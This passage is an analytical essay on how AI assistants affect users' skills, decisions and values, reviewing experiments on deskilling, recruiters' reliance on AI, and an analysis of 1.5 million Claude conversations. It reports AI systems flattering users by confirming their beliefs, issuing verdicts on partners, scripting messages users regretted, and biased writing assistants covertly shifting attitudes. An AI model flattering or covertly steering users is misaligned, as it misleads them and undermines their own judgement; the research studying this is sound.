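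A person also needs some persistence, because someone who stopped thinking at the first difficulty would rarely finish evaluating anything. Ferdman counts persistence as part of the will. It is unclear how much of it a person needs, since many people who run their lives well give up on crosswords and tax forms within minutes. Giving up would threaten their agency if they also did it with questions about how to live.

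### Why users struggle to know when to doubt an AI system

Buijsman and colleagues use an idea from the philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain why monitoring matters. While a tool works, its user attends to the job and hardly notices the tool. A gardener thinks about the soil until she feels the shovel's handle crack, and then she looks at the shovel. Using any tool well requires switching at the right moment from relying on it to examining it. Pilots memorise what to do when each warning light comes on, but in the Boeing 737 Max incidents, the pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it. Buijsman and colleagues count this as damage to the pilots' competence as well as a fault in the aircraft.

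AI systems have no such warning lights, although their errors do follow patterns. An image-recognition program that relies too heavily on colour, for example, may mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas. But the user usually can't see what a system relies on, or whether her question differs from its training data, so she has to fall back on a general claim about its reliability.

People without such signals sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises a study of each mistake. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI made consultants more productive on tasks it could handle, but made their work worse on tasks beyond its abilities, because they anchored on its output. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their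 average performance. Neither result shows a lasting loss, since the consultants might have judged as well as before once they stopped using AI.

Buijsman and colleagues also expect two kinds of damage that build up over time. In cognitive deskilling, people lose access to the information they need to maintain or develop skilled judgement. In metacognitive deskilling, they lose confidence in the judgements they make without AI. The evidence cited includes research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems, and research in which auditors who had worked mainly with audit software did worse on audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues.

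The auditors' result suggests that they lost a skill or never acquired it. The doctors' result is ambiguous, because lower confidence can be an improvement. A doctor who discovers that a system catches tumours she misses should become less confident. She has lost something only if she becomes less confident than her accuracy warrants, and so stops overruling the system when she is right. To show such a loss, researchers have to compare people's confidence with their accuracy.

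In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with between 21 and 36 people each time. By the last survey, nearly all of them used AI every day. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8% gave a correct answer, and belief that the answers were correct exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they had no comparison group, and people may be just as overconfident about hard problems when they work without AI. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence that AI users judge their own performance badly.

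### Experiments in which AI users later did worse alone

Randomised experiments give better evidence about skills because chance decides who gets AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, it took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classes at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics problems in four 90-minute sessions. One group used only textbooks and notes. A second also had "GPT Base", an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model, instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

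GPT Base raised students' practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. The researchers then gave everyone an exam without AI. Students who had used GPT Base scored 17% worse than the control group, who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor students did no better than the control group, as The Hechinger Report noted. Many GPT Base users had asked for solutions and copied them, yet they did not think they had learned any less.

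The students' mistaken impression of how much they had learned bears more directly on their agency than their grades do. A student can decide whether the time saved by copying is worth the lost learning only if she knows that she isn't learning. Still, the exam covered only topics from the practice sessions, so the experiment provides no evidence that the GPT Base students became worse at anything they could already do. They learned less new mathematics than they might have, which is never-skilling on a small scale.

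In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning to use Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, and most had at least seven years' programming experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, reading code and finding errors.

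InfoQ (2026) reported that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group learned to find errors from their own mistakes, since the typical member ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. People who oversee code written by AI need this skill to see what is wrong with it.

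Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and found six patterns of use. Four people let the assistant write everything, finished fastest and scored 39%. Four others kept asking it to find and fix their errors, took the longest and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, dealt with errors themselves and scored 65%, close to the control group's average. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. But the scores suggest that getting code from an assistant doesn't have to prevent learning if the user then works to understand it.

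*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, which tested whether people also become more likely to give up after using AI. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the answers, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group, which had worked without AI throughout, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

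Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass that check by copying from GPT-5. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand. The difference shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A third experiment gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The AI group answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

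In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the control group. The two groups of AI users had scored similarly on the test beforehand, but they might still have differed in how much they cared about the task, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

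Liu and colleagues propose two explanations for why people give up sooner. People who have just received answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary effort takes too long. They may also never find out what they can do alone, which would make them poor judges of whether a hard problem is worth another attempt. The second explanation would link persistence to monitoring, but the experiments did not test either explanation.

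There are reasons to interpret the skipping cautiously. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on their score. Someone who skips a fraction problem under those conditions may still persist for weeks with a decision about her daughter's school. The control group had also just practised on a dozen similar problems, so its improvement, rather than any harm to the AI users, may explain part of the difference in correct answers. Finally, Liu and colleagues could only ask people not to use other AI tools, and some may have ignored the request. When Shen and Tamkin ran a pilot on a site that recruits online workers, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and around a quarter still did so after stricter instructions.

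### Experiments in which AI users learned as much or more

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more with AI. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes in a supervised computer room to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half could use any AI tool, with a ChatGPT account (GPT-4o) already open, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote a second essay.

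On the first test, the students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The essays they wrote that week without AI were also clearer and more relevant to the question, but their advantage in overall quality was too uncertain to count as a finding. Cheating, which supervisors saw or students admitted more often in the AI group, may explain some of the gain on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that it explains at most about a third.

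These students mostly used ChatGPT differently from the Turkish high-school students. They most often asked it to explain concepts, and the group with AI spent less of its time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes sorted the AI users by their conversations. About half worked with ChatGPT, for example by asking it to explain something, and about a third had it do the work, usually by drafting the essay. Those who had it do the work wrote much better first essays than the control group, which never had AI. A week later, when they had to write without AI, they did no better and no worse than the control group.

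The setting probably helped as well, because the students had to stay in the room even if they finished early. Contractor and Reyes therefore describe their result as learning per unit of time, and warn that students who use AI to finish sooner might learn less overall. The gains were also close to zero for the students with the lowest grades or entrance-test scores.

Contractor and Reyes's study also offers some evidence on self-monitoring. After the second test, they asked students how much AI had changed their score, or would have changed it. Students who had worked without AI predicted a benefit of 25 points, about five times the measured effect of 5.1. Those with access to AI guessed 3.8 points. So people who use AI can sometimes judge its effect on them fairly accurately, though these students had just taken a test without it, which most people never do.

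The table compares the groups' results when they worked without AI. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 means that about 58% of the higher-scoring group beat the lower-scoring group's average, and a difference of 0.74 means that about 77% do.

| Experiment | People compared | Model | Unaided test | AI group against control group |
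|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chat | Nearly 1,000 high-school students across all groups | GPT-4 | Mathematics exam | 0.19 lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | As above | GPT-4 | Mathematics exam | About the same |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | GPT-4o | Quiz on a new code library | 0.74 lower |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults | GPT-5 | Three fraction problems | 0.45 lower |
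| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | GPT-5 | Three fraction problems | 0.20 lower |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults | GPT-5 | Three reading questions | 0.42 lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Mainly GPT-4o | Test on a new topic, same day and a week later | 0.27 higher both times |

When Contractor and Reyes combined their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments, the average effect of AI on later unaided performance was a gain of 0.18. Losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for learners, and gains often came from experiments in which it was designed to coach them. The average should not reassure people who use an ordinary chatbot, because many of the experiments tested tutoring programs that researchers or teachers had designed to promote learning.

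Experiments with AI help designed for learning tend to support this explanation. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* studied 274 people learning mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received none improved by less than 2%. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI was forbidden to supply answers and had to ask about strategy. It concludes that AI can support students' control of their own learning under such rules. The evidence is weaker where researchers graded work that students had prepared with AI. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a custom chatbot clearly improved such work, but the difference on a later two-question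 memory test could have been due to chance.

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, but changes in how people use AI may matter more than changes in the models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools many earlier studies, found no reliable difference between ChatGPT versions in their effect on learning. Shen and Tamkin expect worse results from agents, programs that carry out a whole coding task on their own, because the user no longer even has to think about what to ask.

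### People who already had the skill

The people in most of these experiments were learning something new. To find out whether people lose skills they already have, researchers must test practised people before and after a long period of using AI. The best-known such study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at several centres who had begun to use AI that marks possible growths. Singh and colleagues report that, after routine use of the system, the share of unassisted examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

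That is a relative fall of about a fifth, and it is more worrying than a few missed fraction problems because it happened in the real work of skilled people. But Budzyń and colleagues observed the doctors without randomly assigning them to use AI. Other things, such as the patients' ages or the number of examinations in a day, may have changed at the same time, and some of these could lower the detection rate without any change in skill. If the doctors did get worse, they lost a visual skill or the habit of looking hard. The figures do not show how long the loss lasted, or whether the doctors reasoned any worse about anything else. The possible harm to patients is serious whichever explanation is right.

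A randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) suggests that some effects on learning can last. According to Liu and colleagues, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse later on. The trial tested how well they retained knowledge, so it bears on recall, the part of reasoning that a person can most easily support with notes or a search engine. Its result conflicts with the gain that Contractor and Reyes measured after a week. Perhaps the two groups of students used AI differently, but neither result establishes what happens to most students.

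Other widely discussed studies provide weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays with or without ChatGPT, and called the result an "accumulation of cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues include this among the studies whose samples are too small to settle much. Even in a larger sample, lower brain activity while ChatGPT drafts an essay would show only that writers were not using an ability, not that they had lost it.

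Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI, as Shen and Tamkin note. Contractor and Reyes also draw on the survey to say that workers' effort moves from doing a task to overseeing it. People may misremember how hard they thought, and thinking less about a routine email is often sensible. If the workers do spend more time checking, AI may even give them more practice at evaluation, though the survey can't show whether they check well.

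Gerlich (2025) studied critical thinking in general, which is closer to a capacity for judgement than skill at fractions or colonoscopy is, and found that frequent users of AI tended to think less critically and offload more mental work. Buijsman and colleagues cite this as suggesting that using AI leads to a loss of critical thinking skills and so harms metacognition. But a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. People who dislike weighing arguments may use AI more to avoid it, and differences in age or education could affect both AI use and critical thinking. The result is a good reason to run an experiment, but it is very weak evidence of harm on its own.

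Impressions from the workplace are weaker evidence still. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. They may be right, but when a worker stops doing a task, a manager can easily mistake that for a loss of skill.

People learn a particular task less well when they let AI do it during practice, and this is the best-supported conclusion in the research. Randomised experiments with several kinds of learner support it, and it fits what teachers have long known about copying. The evidence that experts lose established skills comes mainly from observational studies, and the colonoscopy study is the most troubling of these. The claim that AI use weakens reasoning in general is based on surveys, which can't establish it.

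Some research that people cite as evidence of loss shows only that people failed to gain. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not once the AI was gone. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Someone who takes off an exoskeleton is no weaker than before she put it on, and the consultants were likewise back where they had started. That is disappointing for anyone who hoped they would learn, but it didn't reduce their agency.

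### Has anyone fallen below the minimum?

None of these studies shows a person falling below the minimum that agency requires, and few could have. Apart from the surveys, each tested people on one kind of task, usually within an hour of using AI. A person could get every fraction problem in Liu's experiments wrong and still judge well whether to leave her husband. The reading test is a little more relevant to agency, since people need to follow a text to evaluate the reasons in it. But the AI group answered about three-quarters of those questions correctly, and had used GPT-5 for only a few minutes.

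An average can also hide large losses in a few people. If a thousand people each became slightly worse at spotting a bad argument, they would probably all stay well above the minimum needed for agency. The average could fall by the same amount if a few of them stopped judging arguments altogether and the rest lost nothing. Only the second case would involve a loss of agency, and researchers who report only the average can't tell which case occurred.

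To detect such a loss, a study would have to follow people for months or years and test them without AI on several unrelated matters. It might give them a landlord's letter, a leaflet about a medicine and a friend's business plan, each with a mistake in the reasoning, and ask what is wrong and how sure they are. It would also have to test whether they can reconsider something they want when they meet a good reason against it. If someone got worse at all of these, that would suggest a weakened capacity. To show that they had fallen below the minimum, the researchers would also need evidence that they could no longer correct their own plans even after the mistakes became plain. Assigning people to years of dependence would be unethical, so the study would have to observe people who chose it, which would raise the same doubts about cause as the surveys.

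Companies that run AI assistants observe millions of people over long periods, but their usage records show people using their existing abilities with AI, not whether they are forming new ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Controlled experiments can measure whether people form new abilities, but only in small groups. A widespread decline could therefore go unnoticed for some time, though the paper does not claim that one is under way.

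The evidence is thinnest for young children. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so even the Turkish students had years of practice at working things out for themselves before they could ask it for answers. The experiments tested how a little AI use affected people, almost all of whom could already evaluate an argument and notice a doubt. None of the experiments followed children who had an assistant from their first year of school. Those children may have to develop these abilities while an easier option is always available.

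## Decision-making: relying on AI for what to value and choose

Someone who reasons well about facts still has to decide what she wants and what to do about it. Suppose a retired bus driver has £40,000 in savings, and his daughter mentions that she has found premises for a café. She hasn't asked him for money, so he first has to notice that he has a decision to make. Next he has to settle what he wants the savings for, such as security in old age, helping his daughter, or treating her and her brother equally. Then he weighs the options, which include a gift, a loan and saying nothing. He commits to one and stops reopening the question. Finally, he carries it out, for example by transferring the money and telling his son.

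People seldom take these five steps in order. He may discover how much fairness matters to him only when he imagines the conversation with his son. But separating the steps helps show which he could give to an AI assistant and still make the decision himself.

### Which steps a person can hand over

Carrying out a decision is the last step and the easiest to hand over. If an assistant fills in a father's transfer form and drafts his loan agreement, the decision is as much his as if a solicitor had done the paperwork. The exceptions are acts whose value depends on who performs them. If the assistant writes the message telling his son about the decision, the son may reasonably feel that his father never told him.

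He can also hand over much of the weighing. An assistant can work out how long the rest of his savings would last and list what tends to go wrong when parents lend to children. But its recommendation will depend on how much weight it gives each consideration. If it treats the loan purely as an investment, it will probably advise him not to lend. He doesn't need to check the arithmetic, but he must be able to see that this advice leaves out what he cares about most.

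Other people can help him notice a decision, as a friend might by remarking that his daughter was surely hinting. But he can't leave all the noticing to an assistant, because he can't correct it about a matter it never raises. If it answered his daughter's messages for him, it might send her warm congratulations on the premises, and he would not know there had been anything to decide. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe good practical judgement as largely a matter of seeing what a situation calls for, which no rulebook fully captures. They write mainly about soldiers, and they also claim that AI systems cannot have this sensitivity. Even if they are wrong about AI, a person who no longer sees what matters in a situation has nothing to deliberate about.

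He can take suggestions about his ends from anyone. An assistant might point out that he has mentioned his son four times, and he might realise that he is more worried about fairness than about the money. But if he adopts an end only because the assistant recommends it, he is like someone who accepts a moral verdict on testimony, and he won't know what the end requires of him when his son asks for a loan next year.

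People sometimes hand over even the commitment to one option. A couple who like two flats equally may toss a coin. The choice is still theirs, because they judged that either flat would do and agreed before the toss to accept the result.

### Having the final say

A person can keep the final choice but lose control of the steps before it. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States. The recruiters believed they had the final say over hiring, but they used generative AI to define job qualifications, write interview scoring guides and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter who compares two AI-written summaries against an AI-written scoring guide chooses between the candidates, but she may never have asked herself what the job needs. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" of such decisions.

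Even before AI, a hiring manager typically defined the job, so recruiters did not control every step. But a recruiter can ask the manager why the job requires a degree, and expect a reason. If the manager copied the requirement from a chatbot, perhaps neither of them has a reason for it.

The interviews show how recruiters describe their work, but not whether they would have hired different candidates without AI. Only 19 of the 560 people the researchers contacted through LinkedIn took part. Many recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because their superiors wanted it or applicants were already using it. They had therefore lost some control to their employers before they lost any to software.

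### Delegation as a use of autonomy

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. Warned by the goddess Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, and they keep rowing. Giving up control while the song lasts lets him govern his life better than he would have with his hands free, because he wanted both to hear the song and to survive it.

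Odysseus can't revoke his order to keep him tied to the mast while the Sirens sing, and the order would be useless if he could. It is still a sound use of his autonomy, because Circe has told him what the song does, which gives him good reason beforehand to distrust anything he says under its influence. The order also lapses once the ship is out of earshot. If he had told his crew to ignore him for the next ten years, they would have had to ignore him even if he had learned something that gave him good reason to change his mind.

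A client can cancel a standing instruction to an investment manager whenever she likes. She might tell him to keep half her money in government bonds and avoid tobacco companies, then not think about shares for a year. Her instruction is informed if she knows what kinds of decision he will make, how much she could lose and how he earns his fee. She doesn't need to be able to choose shares herself, but to cancel for a good reason, she needs statements she can follow and some idea of what the money is for.

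Suppose a man tells an AI assistant to handle his invitations and protect his evenings. Over a year it declines forty of them and shows him only the ones it has accepted. He is free to cancel the instruction, but nothing he sees gives him a reason to, and his old friends stop inviting him. A monthly list of refusals would let him discover that the instruction had a drawback he hadn't foreseen. If he read the list and decided that he was happy with his quiet evenings, he would still be exercising his autonomy, even if he answered few invitations himself.

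Sharma and colleagues see potential for harm when adults choose to put themselves under someone else's authority, especially where informed consent or adequate safeguards are missing.

### Medicine's test of decision-making capacity

Doctors need a minimum standard for decisions, because they have to know when a patient's refusal of treatment is one they must respect. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed an influential one in 1988. It consists of four abilities:

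- understanding, which means that the patient can grasp what the doctor tells her about her illness and the possible treatments;
- appreciation, which means that she recognises that this information applies to her;
- reasoning, which means that she can compare the options and their consequences in the light of what she wants;
- expressing a choice, which means that she can state a decision and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

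Appreciation is the least obvious of these. In 1978 a Tennessee court heard the case of Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman with gangrene in both feet who refused to have them amputated. She was lucid about other subjects, but she believed her feet were black from soot or dirt. Someone in her position may understand that gangrene kills people and still not see that she has it.

The standard is a minimum because a patient can meet it and still choose badly. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion meets it if he understands that he may die. The standard also applies to one decision at a time, so a patient may be able to decide about a flu jab but not about heart surgery. Patients may have help in meeting it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids treating a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps have been taken to help them do so.

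By this standard, a patient who needs a chatbot to explain what a stent is can be as capable as one who needs a nurse to explain it, but she has to use the explanation herself. The woman who reads out a chatbot's reasons could repeat what it told her about a vaccine. A doctor might then ask whether she would still want the vaccine if the disease were much rarer. If she could only type the question into her phone and read out the reply, the doctor would have no evidence that she could reason about the vaccine.

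Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the standard for competence should rise with the risk. A patient who accepts a safe and effective antibiotic needs to understand very little. If she refuses it and will probably die as a result, they would require much more of her. The same patient may therefore be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, even though both choices depend on the same facts, which are no harder to grasp when the danger is greater. Buchanan and Brock's reason is that any standard has to balance the risk of overruling someone who can decide for herself against the risk of failing to protect someone who can't, and the second mistake does more harm when the stakes are high.

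Their reasoning also suggests that the more a person stands to lose from a decision, the more she should understand before she lets an assistant make it for her. She can let it choose her music without knowing how it chooses, but before it moves her pension, she should know what she might lose and whether she could undo the move. In medicine, a doctor who finds that a patient lacks capacity can have someone else decide for her. Nobody should gain that power over a person merely because she relies on a chatbot, so outside medicine this sliding standard is better used as advice to users and to the companies that design assistants.

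The medical test of decision-making capacity doesn't cover recognising that there is a decision to make, finding the options, or carrying out the choice. By the time a doctor applies it, somebody has noticed the illness, told the patient that she has to choose and listed the treatments. A person could pass it at every appointment and still fail to notice most of the decisions in the rest of her life. A patient who sincerely chooses to stop drinking also passes, even if she will never manage to stop.

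Above all, the test does not require that a person's values be her own. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart (2003) interviewed a small group of young women with anorexia nervosa, who did well on a standard interview based on the four abilities. They understood their illness and its dangers and reasoned clearly about treatment. But some of them said that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. If the illness gave them that value, they could judge their situation accurately and still choose by a standard that was not really theirs. The four abilities cover the competence condition of autonomy but not the authenticity condition. This omission is reasonable, because doctors who could overrule patients for having the wrong values would have far too much power. But it means an AI user could pass the medical test even if an assistant had changed what she wants.

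### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues looked for threats to users' values as well as to their beliefs and actions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for three kinds of distortion.

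The three kinds of distortion (of reality, value judgement and action) match the three parts of the researchers' definition of disempowerment. A conversation has potential for value judgement distortion when the user delegates moral judgements to the AI, and for action distortion when she lets it make value-laden choices or write what she will say. The table shows the results, and its third column describes conversations with moderate or severe potential.

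| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Commonest way it arose | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | The AI flattered users by confirming what they already believed | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | The AI passed judgement on people's characters | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | The AI wrote complete messages or scripts | 0.018% |

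These percentages are small, but if people held 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, the first would mean about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for society and culture, about 5% for health and wellness, and less than 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

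Users mostly asked for the judgements and scripts the AI gave them, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "what should I say", and they rarely disputed the reply. In some conversations about romance, the AI called partners "toxic" or told users they must leave. In others, it wrote message after message for the user to send, with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. Some users who depended heavily on the AI asked it whether to shower or eat first.

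Some users later regretted following the AI's advice. In one group of about fifty cases, users had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to lovers, former partners or relatives. They then told it things like "I regretted it instantly" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

Such regret is evidence of harm, but it also shows that these users could still recognise when an action did not fit their values. Someone who had lost that ability would not feel this regret, so this method would probably miss her. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that value judgement distortion may have occurred even though they detected none, because they could detect it only if a user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

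To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, to which users had given a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have started giving ratings.

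Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This might reflect a real wish to defer, but it could also cause trouble because companies use ratings to train assistants. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that a user had already acted or judged against her own values. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

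Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, which may never occur. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but who may use that power entirely for the patient's good. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a user rewrote the AI's draft or talked to her sister before sending it. The ratings are also rough, because although over 95% were within one level of human judgements, one level on a four-level scale can separate moderate from severe.

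Even perfect ratings would describe what happened to users, not what they were able to do. A man who has Claude write fifty messages to a woman he likes may be capable of writing his own. One of the AI-generated summaries describes such users as carrying on "without developing independent communication capacity", but nobody could establish that from a single conversation. Researchers would have to see how he communicates without Claude, such as on a date.

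### Can an assistant change its users' values?

Buijsman and colleagues worry that AI assistants may gradually change what people value. They accept that a person's values can properly change as her life does. But for a change to be authentic, they argue, she should be able to judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees the world and decides what to do. To judge this, she must be able, at least in principle, to become aware of the change. Otherwise she can't reject it, and many such changes could add up to values she would never have accepted.

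Some of their evidence comes from an experiment with an early writing assistant, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third worked alone. The rest saw suggestions for how to continue their text from GPT-3, a language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who worked alone.

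Participants' answers to a survey afterwards also shifted. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had worked alone. Few noticed the bias. Among participants who agreed with the assistant's slant, 10% said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who wrote quickly were more affected, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

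Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues' 2026 paper *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons among the issues. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, participants moved nearly half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions moved towards its position. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the effect.

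*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how this happens. The researchers had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each session to the writer and asked what she had been thinking. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often before she had worked out what she thought. She would read the suggestion, ask herself whether she agreed, and build on it if she did. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

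Like the recruiters who believed they had the final say, the writers could reject any suggestion they disliked. But a person who spends her time judging suggestions may never ask what she would have said without them.

AI can also change people's minds when they aren't writing. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI-generated summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the summary's position than those who saw none. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces were more happy or more sad. When a biased AI system disagreed with them, they changed about a third of their answers. These results are less worrying than those from the writing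 experiments, because it is often reasonable to change one's mind after reading a summary or hearing a second opinion.

None of these experiments shows that anyone's values changed. A person may turn against standardised tests because she now thinks they predict less than she had assumed, while caring as much as before about fairness to pupils. The writing experiments also did not establish that the shifts last for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation had faded after that long. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study by Vicente and Matute in which people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system went on making its errors after the researchers removed it, but the study concerned only image classification and the effect lasted for one further task. It is a reasonable conjecture that small shifts build up into a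 change of values, but nobody has tested it over the years it would take.

### If all values come from influence

A fair reply is that everyone gets their values from influences they did not choose. A woman whose parents were nurses may care deeply about looking after people, and she probably never noticed herself coming to care. Nobody would call her compassion inauthentic because of that. If unnoticed influence made a value inauthentic, hardly anyone would have values of their own.

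Buijsman and colleagues can partly answer this because they require only that a person could become aware of a change. The nurses' daughter can look back and see where her compassion came from. But awareness can't be all that matters, since Williams-Ceci's participants kept their new attitudes even after the researchers explained the bias. Perhaps they had thought about the arguments and found them good, in which case the attitudes would clearly be their own. But the explanation may also have come too late to make any difference, and then it is less clear that the attitudes were theirs.

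Whether an influence is intentional or careless does not settle whether the resulting value is a person's own. Loving parents shape their children on purpose, while a language model may favour one side of an issue by accident, as Jakesch and colleagues point out. Intention and carelessness do matter for deciding whom to hold responsible, and Buijsman and colleagues mention theorists who define manipulation by one or the other.

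A better criterion is whether the person could still have a reason to keep the value after learning how he came to have it. Suppose that, after two years of planning his weekends with an assistant, a man cares more about getting things done and less about the choir he used to sing in. If the assistant had regularly asked him what he enjoyed, and he had gradually admitted that the choir bored him, learning this would give him no reason to doubt the change. If the assistant had instead praised busy weekends because users who received such praise opened the app more often, he would have a reason to reconsider, since the praise had nothing to do with whether busy weekends were good for him.

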